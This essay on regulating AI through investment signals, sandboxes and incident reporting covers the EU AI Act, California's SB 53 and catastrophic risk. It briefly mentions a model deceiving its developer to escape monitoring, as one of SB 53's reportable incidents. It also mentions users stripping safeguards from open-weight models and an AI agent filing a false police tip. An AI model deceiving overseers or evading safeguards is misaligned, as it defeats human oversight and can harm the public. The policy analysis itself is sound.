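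Such a plan would be harder to carry out than collecting deal records, because companies often want people to know that they have raised money but have less reason to publicise injuries. If reports can lead to penalties, a company may record less. Its customers may also object. A carmaker can make its cars safer by recording how people brake and steer. But if the police could use the same records to fine drivers, some buyers would choose a car that recorded less, and both the carmaker and the police would lose the information.

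Some evidence suggests that people react this way. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how American intelligence agencies used data from private companies, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people searched less for certain sensitive terms. Part of that reaction may have come from learning that the surveillance had been secret, so a publicly known scheme might have a smaller effect.

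A regulator can reduce the problem by asking for totals instead of records about individuals, or by promising not to use reports as grounds for fines. But totals don't show which customers suffer, and the promise removes a penalty. Making reports compulsory would stop companies from refusing to report, but they could still design products that collect less data.

### Who decides what the data mean

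In *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt asks the more basic question of whether data-driven decisions count as law or only as regulation. The paper discusses machine-learning systems that predict legal outcomes or search for legal arguments, but not investment data. Hildebrandt proposes letting developers, lawyers and the people affected challenge such a system's design, much as opposing sides challenge each other in court.

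This objection mostly doesn't apply to a watch list, because a watch list doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. It applies more to the scooter loop, where a number can lead directly to a restriction. Bayamlioglu and Leenes write in *The 'rule of law' implications of data-driven decision-making* that public authorities used to design the standards behind automated decisions deliberately, but increasingly derive them from data. If a council chose the threshold of five injuries after a debate, a scooter company can ask for its reasons and argue for six. But there may be nobody who can explain the number if software derived it from past accidents. The council can keep the loop within the law by choosing the threshold itself, publishing its reasons and hearing appeals.

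Kołacz and Quintavalla, writing with Orlin Yalnazov, explain another limit of monitoring in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* They distinguish risk, where people know what could go wrong and need to find out how often it will, from uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible harms. Their example of risk is self-driving cars, because everyone knows that cars crash. Their example of uncertainty is 3D printing, because nobody can fully predict its future uses.

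Kaal and Vermeulen would leave known risks mostly to the courts, and they give the early motor car as an example. American judges first required drivers to look and listen at railway crossings, as horsemen already had to, and when accidents kept increasing they required drivers to stop as well. But lawsuits produce few forecasts, because someone claiming £50,000 will not pay £100,000 for a study, even if its results would save many lives.

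Sandboxes and monitoring could fill that gap, because they can measure a known risk before it causes many lawsuits. They are much less useful against uncertainty. The scooter company reports injuries because somebody thought to ask about them. A six-month trial of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, at its launch in 1969 would have shown whether messages arrived, but nobody would have thought to look for most of the crimes people later committed online.

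Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov, who would leave such technologies to the legislature, concede that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies are uncertain, and that a technology can change category as people learn more about it. This is a reason to use provisional rules rather than have the legislature settle everything at the start. A statute could, for example, limit how many people may use a product in its first year and let an agency raise the limit within set bounds as evidence came in. The agency would not need a new law for each change, but a legislature as gridlocked as the one Kaal describes might never pass the original statute.

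## What the proposal offers for AI systems

Neither the abstract of "How to Regulate Disruptive Innovation" nor Kaal's summary for the Oxford blog mentions artificial intelligence. *Regulation Tomorrow* includes a chart of investment in AI companies, and Vermeulen returned to the subject in a 2018 chapter with Mark Fenwick and Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci.

### What the authors wrote about AI

Fenwick and colleagues' 2018 chapter shows that venture investment in AI rose between 2012 and 2016, both in money and in number of deals. A regulator who kept Kaal and Vermeulen's watch list would therefore have added AI years before ChatGPT. But Fenwick and colleagues use the figures to show how important AI has become for business, not to decide what to regulate or when. They advise governments to set up sandboxes and to encourage large companies to work with start-ups, partly so that a region can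 attract AI companies.

Kaal and Vermeulen define AI broadly, from chess programs to the self-aware machines of Hollywood films, which they thought were probably decades away. A broad definition stops regulators from overlooking what simpler systems already do, such as reviewing loan agreements. It also makes an investment curve harder to use, because a single curve covers loan software, chatbots and self-driving cars.

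The chapter's claims about uncertainty are a bigger problem for the original proposal. Fenwick and colleagues argue that any list of a new technology's possible effects will be incomplete, and that people increasingly can't understand the systems they build. If so, investors don't know all the possible effects either, and their decisions can't reveal risks they don't know about. *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* would leave technologies of this kind to the legislature, while Fenwick and colleagues prefer experiments.

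Kaal's later work took a different approach. Kaal's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists papers on AI from 2021 onwards, including *How Decentralized Systems Can Upgrade AI* and *AI Governance Via Web3 Reputation System*. Web3 loosely means online services that run on blockchains, which are shared records that no single organisation controls. None of the AI papers has a title about investment data, and one of Kaal's 2023 articles is about shortcomings in the venture capital market.

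In a reputation system, people rate those they have dealt with, as buyers rate sellers on an online marketplace. Unlike investment records, ratings of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, would at least describe how the agents behave, but the ratings have to be honest. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied a blockchain registry of AI agent ratings and found that the ratings were cheap to manipulate. Kaal did not design that registry, but any system that lets strangers post ratings has to deal with the same weakness.

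None of this work applies the timing rule to the AI boom of the 2020s. The deal records make it possible to try.

### The timing rule and the AI boom

CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) reports $285.5 billion of venture funding worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, a quarterly record and twice the previous quarter's total. OpenAI raised 43% of it in one $122 billion round. Yet investors made only 6,598 deals, the fewest since late 2016. A regulator would therefore see a boom or a slump depending on whether they measured total funding or the number of deals.

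For AI alone, funding and the number of deals also moved in opposite directions. AI companies raised $226.2 billion in that quarter, up from $71.5 billion, while the number of deals fell from 2,076 to 1,965. Without OpenAI, AI funding would still have risen by nearly half.

Over a longer period, the deal count is even more misleading. Investors made 1,986 AI deals in the first quarter of 2022 and slightly fewer in the same quarter four years later, although quarterly funding grew nearly eightfold. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the quarter with the fewest AI deals of the period.

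The number of AI deals stayed flat because venture investors were making far fewer deals overall. AI's share of all deals rose from 12% to 30% over the same four years, so the share is probably a better indicator than the count. Kaal's summary doesn't specify which measure regulators should use, and they would see growth in the share but not in the count.

CB Insights also publishes the share of AI deals at each stage of company development. Multiplying those shares by the number of deals gives a rough test of the timing rule, under which regulators act once early-stage deals have peaked and later-stage deals are rising sharply. The figures below are quarterly averages, except for the 2026 figure, which covers only one quarter.

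| AI deals per quarter | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding ($ billion) | 20 | 17 | 31 | 54 | 226 |
| All deals | 1,617 | 1,622 | 1,860 | 2,043 | 1,965 |
| Early-stage (approximate) | 1,200 | 1,270 | 1,450 | 1,530 | 1,430 |
| Late-stage (approximate) | 100 | 80 | 90 | 140 | 160 |

Late-stage deals rose by about half in 2025, but early-stage deals were still growing, so under the rule regulators should have waited. The first hint of a peak came in early 2026, but one weak quarter is little evidence. Even if the signal is real, it came more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and by then investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion.

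Lawmakers had started long before. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and that almost 150 became law. By 2025, then, lawmakers didn't need a database of deals to learn that AI deserved attention, although these numbers don't measure the quality of the laws.

Kaal and Vermeulen could fairly reply that AI is many technologies and that regulators should apply the rule to each separately. For example, early-stage investment in chatbots may have peaked while robotics companies were still getting started. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly complain that the media use "AI legislation" for bills on subjects as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems.

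Separate curves would be more useful, but someone would first have to sort the companies. CB Insights lists the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI under the industry "Application & Data Integration", and Waymo, which runs self-driving cars, under taxis and limousines. The stage labels have also become harder to interpret. AMI Labs, a French company, raised $1 billion in March 2026 in a round that CB Insights classes as seed, the earliest stage, although the median early-stage deal that quarter was $3 million. CB Insights lists OpenAI's round, the largest deal of the quarter, as a "corporate minority" investment, so it may not count as late-stage.

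In one respect, investment is more informative about AI than about most technologies, because money invested in an AI company can buy the chips that make its next model more powerful. A very large funding round is therefore a reason to expect a more capable system. Investment in a scooter company, by contrast, reflects a bet that people will want scooters, but it doesn't make the scooters faster. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) includes investor attention and computing resources among the feedback loops that make AI systems more capable.

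The amount raised matters more for this purpose than the number of deals. Just four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Waymo and xAI, raised $175.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 78% of all AI funding. A regulator worried about the most powerful systems could find these companies without statistics on 1,965 deals, and could ask them what they plan to build with the money.

### What the deal records leave out

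Large companies can develop AI without raising venture capital. Fenwick and colleagues cite Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa as examples of how seriously such companies take AI. A company can also disappear from venture records when a larger one buys it. xAI raised $7.5 billion in January 2026, and SpaceX bought it that quarter at a valuation of $250 billion. If SpaceX pays for xAI's next model out of its own funds, that spending will not appear in venture records.

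Venture capital records can also miss smaller companies. According to the 2018 chapter, only 46% of acquired AI companies had ever received venture capital. Fenwick and colleagues conclude that a region needs more than venture capital to build an AI industry. The figure also means that a regulator who relied on venture records would have missed more than half of these companies until another firm bought them. Some were probably too small to matter, but a small company's software can reach many people once a large company owns it.

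Successful companies also leave the venture records when they go public. CB Insights counts 21 AI companies that did so in the first quarter of 2026. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of AI models, listed in that quarter at a valuation of $6.6 billion. A venture total excludes money raised by selling shares to the public, so it could fall just as the leading companies reach their greatest size. Regulators do gain other information, because a listed company has to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks to shareholders.

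Freely released models are even harder to track. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run and modify the models. CB Insights' records include Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has released such models, because it raised $700 million in February 2026. But the records can't show how many people have copied its models or what they use them for. Users can also remove a model's safeguards on a private computer, where no regulator is likely to notice.

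Hu (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argues that open-weight models can't be recalled once they have spread, while the rules assume a provider the authorities can identify. This makes early warning more valuable, since regulators can't retrieve copies after a model's release. It also limits the usefulness of company reports, because the company that built the model may know no more about the copies than the regulator does.

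### Reports from the companies

The European Union and California now require AI companies to report some of the harm their systems cause. These reports are closer than deal records to the feedback that Kaal's dynamic regulation needs.

The EU's AI Act includes both sandboxes and monitoring. As adopted in 2024, it required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026, alone or with other states. A company agrees a plan with the authority running the sandbox and tests its system for a limited time. It then receives a report that it can use as evidence that the system complies with the Act. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines for breaking the Act during the test, but it must still compensate anyone the test harms.

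The provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that selects job applicants, must keep collecting and analysing data on its performance for as long as people use it. The provider keeps most of these data, and the authorities learn of a problem mainly when it is serious enough to report. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

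California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computation used to train them. Its "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

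| Rule | What a company must report | Who receives the report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
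| California, frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The limits in days and hours run from the moment the company learns of the incident, so they don't limit the time it takes to notice one, which can be much longer. If an AI agent submitted a false tip to a police website in July and its developer didn't notice until September, a 15-day limit would start only in September.

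A false tip that injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure probably wouldn't count as an incident under either law anyway. That threshold may be sensible, because an agency that received a report of every mistake would struggle to find the important ones. But minor incidents can be early signs of a fault that later does serious damage, so a regulator who hears only about the serious ones loses some of the warning that Kaal and Vermeulen wanted.

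Delay also does more harm when one system does a great deal of work. Suppose an AI agent carries out a million tasks a day and does something harmful in one of every 100,000. It will cause about ten such incidents a day. A human employee with the same error rate who completed 50 tasks a day would cause one in about five and a half years. A two-month response would be fast compared with the time it takes to pass a law, but the agent would cause about 600 incidents in that time.

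Both laws also provide for their own revision. The Commission must consider each year whether to change the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents reported to it. These provisions are a step toward what Kaal asked for, rules that officials revise through feedback, though they don't use investment data. The legislature would still have to vote on any change to California's definitions.

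### When the first accident is too late

Recent writing on AI governance generally shares Kaal's dislike of permanent rules. Reuel and Undheim want governance and AI to develop together, unlike traditional rules, which they call "one-and-done". Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025), in *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, propose a flexible system of standards and compliance outside ordinary regulation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an American standards body whose tests of frontier models could adapt as the technology changes. *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* notes that this proposal came out the same week as the most powerful Chinese open-weight model so far, which raises the question of what such a body could do about models from companies that don't take part.

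Adaptive rules work well when harm is frequent and fairly small, because regulators can count cases and correct their mistakes, but they work badly for rare, very large disasters. Suppose a type of AI system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of ten years without one is still 82%, compared with 90% if the annual risk were only 1%. After a quiet decade, a regulator could barely tell the two risks apart, even though one is twice the other. Investment would probably have grown throughout, and a regulator who relaxed the rules because of a good record and happy investors would be taking a serious risk on weak evidence.

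Investors also have little reason to consider the full cost of an extreme accident. Shareholders can normally lose only what they put in. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $10 billion and other people bear the rest. Its share price would be much the same whether the possible damage was $100 billion or $1 trillion.

Fenwick and colleagues complain that regulators too often define success as avoiding catastrophe. This complaint is less convincing for AI than for fintech. When a budgeting app fails, its users lose some money and the regulator can learn from the failure. But if the list of AI's possible effects is always incomplete, as the same chapter argues, the missing effects may include a catastrophe.

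Regulators can prepare for a catastrophe without banning AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends a strategy it calls "radical optionality", which aims to preserve democratic governments' ability to make good decisions about AI later. LawAI holds that some policies would make AI meaningfully safer with little harm to innovation, and that governments should adopt these aggressively. Watching investment would fit this strategy, since it costs little and restricts nobody, but it would add very little safety on its own.

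For this purpose, the risk summaries that SB 53 requires are more useful than its incident reports. The largest frontier developers must, normally every three months, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can receive these summaries before anyone has been hurt and before the public can use the model, but their weakness is that each company assesses itself.

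Kaal's example of contingent capital securities, which respond automatically to a bank's losses, suggests how a regulator could act on such information. An AI rule could work similarly. If an independent test found that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to withhold the model until further tests showed that its safeguards worked. The legislature would set the condition and the response beforehand, and an agency could update the tests as models improved.

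Such a rule would depend on the quality of the tests, which may miss an ability that users later discover. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company could then withdraw it or add safeguards. But for an open-weight model, the test before release may be the regulator's only chance to stop it from spreading.
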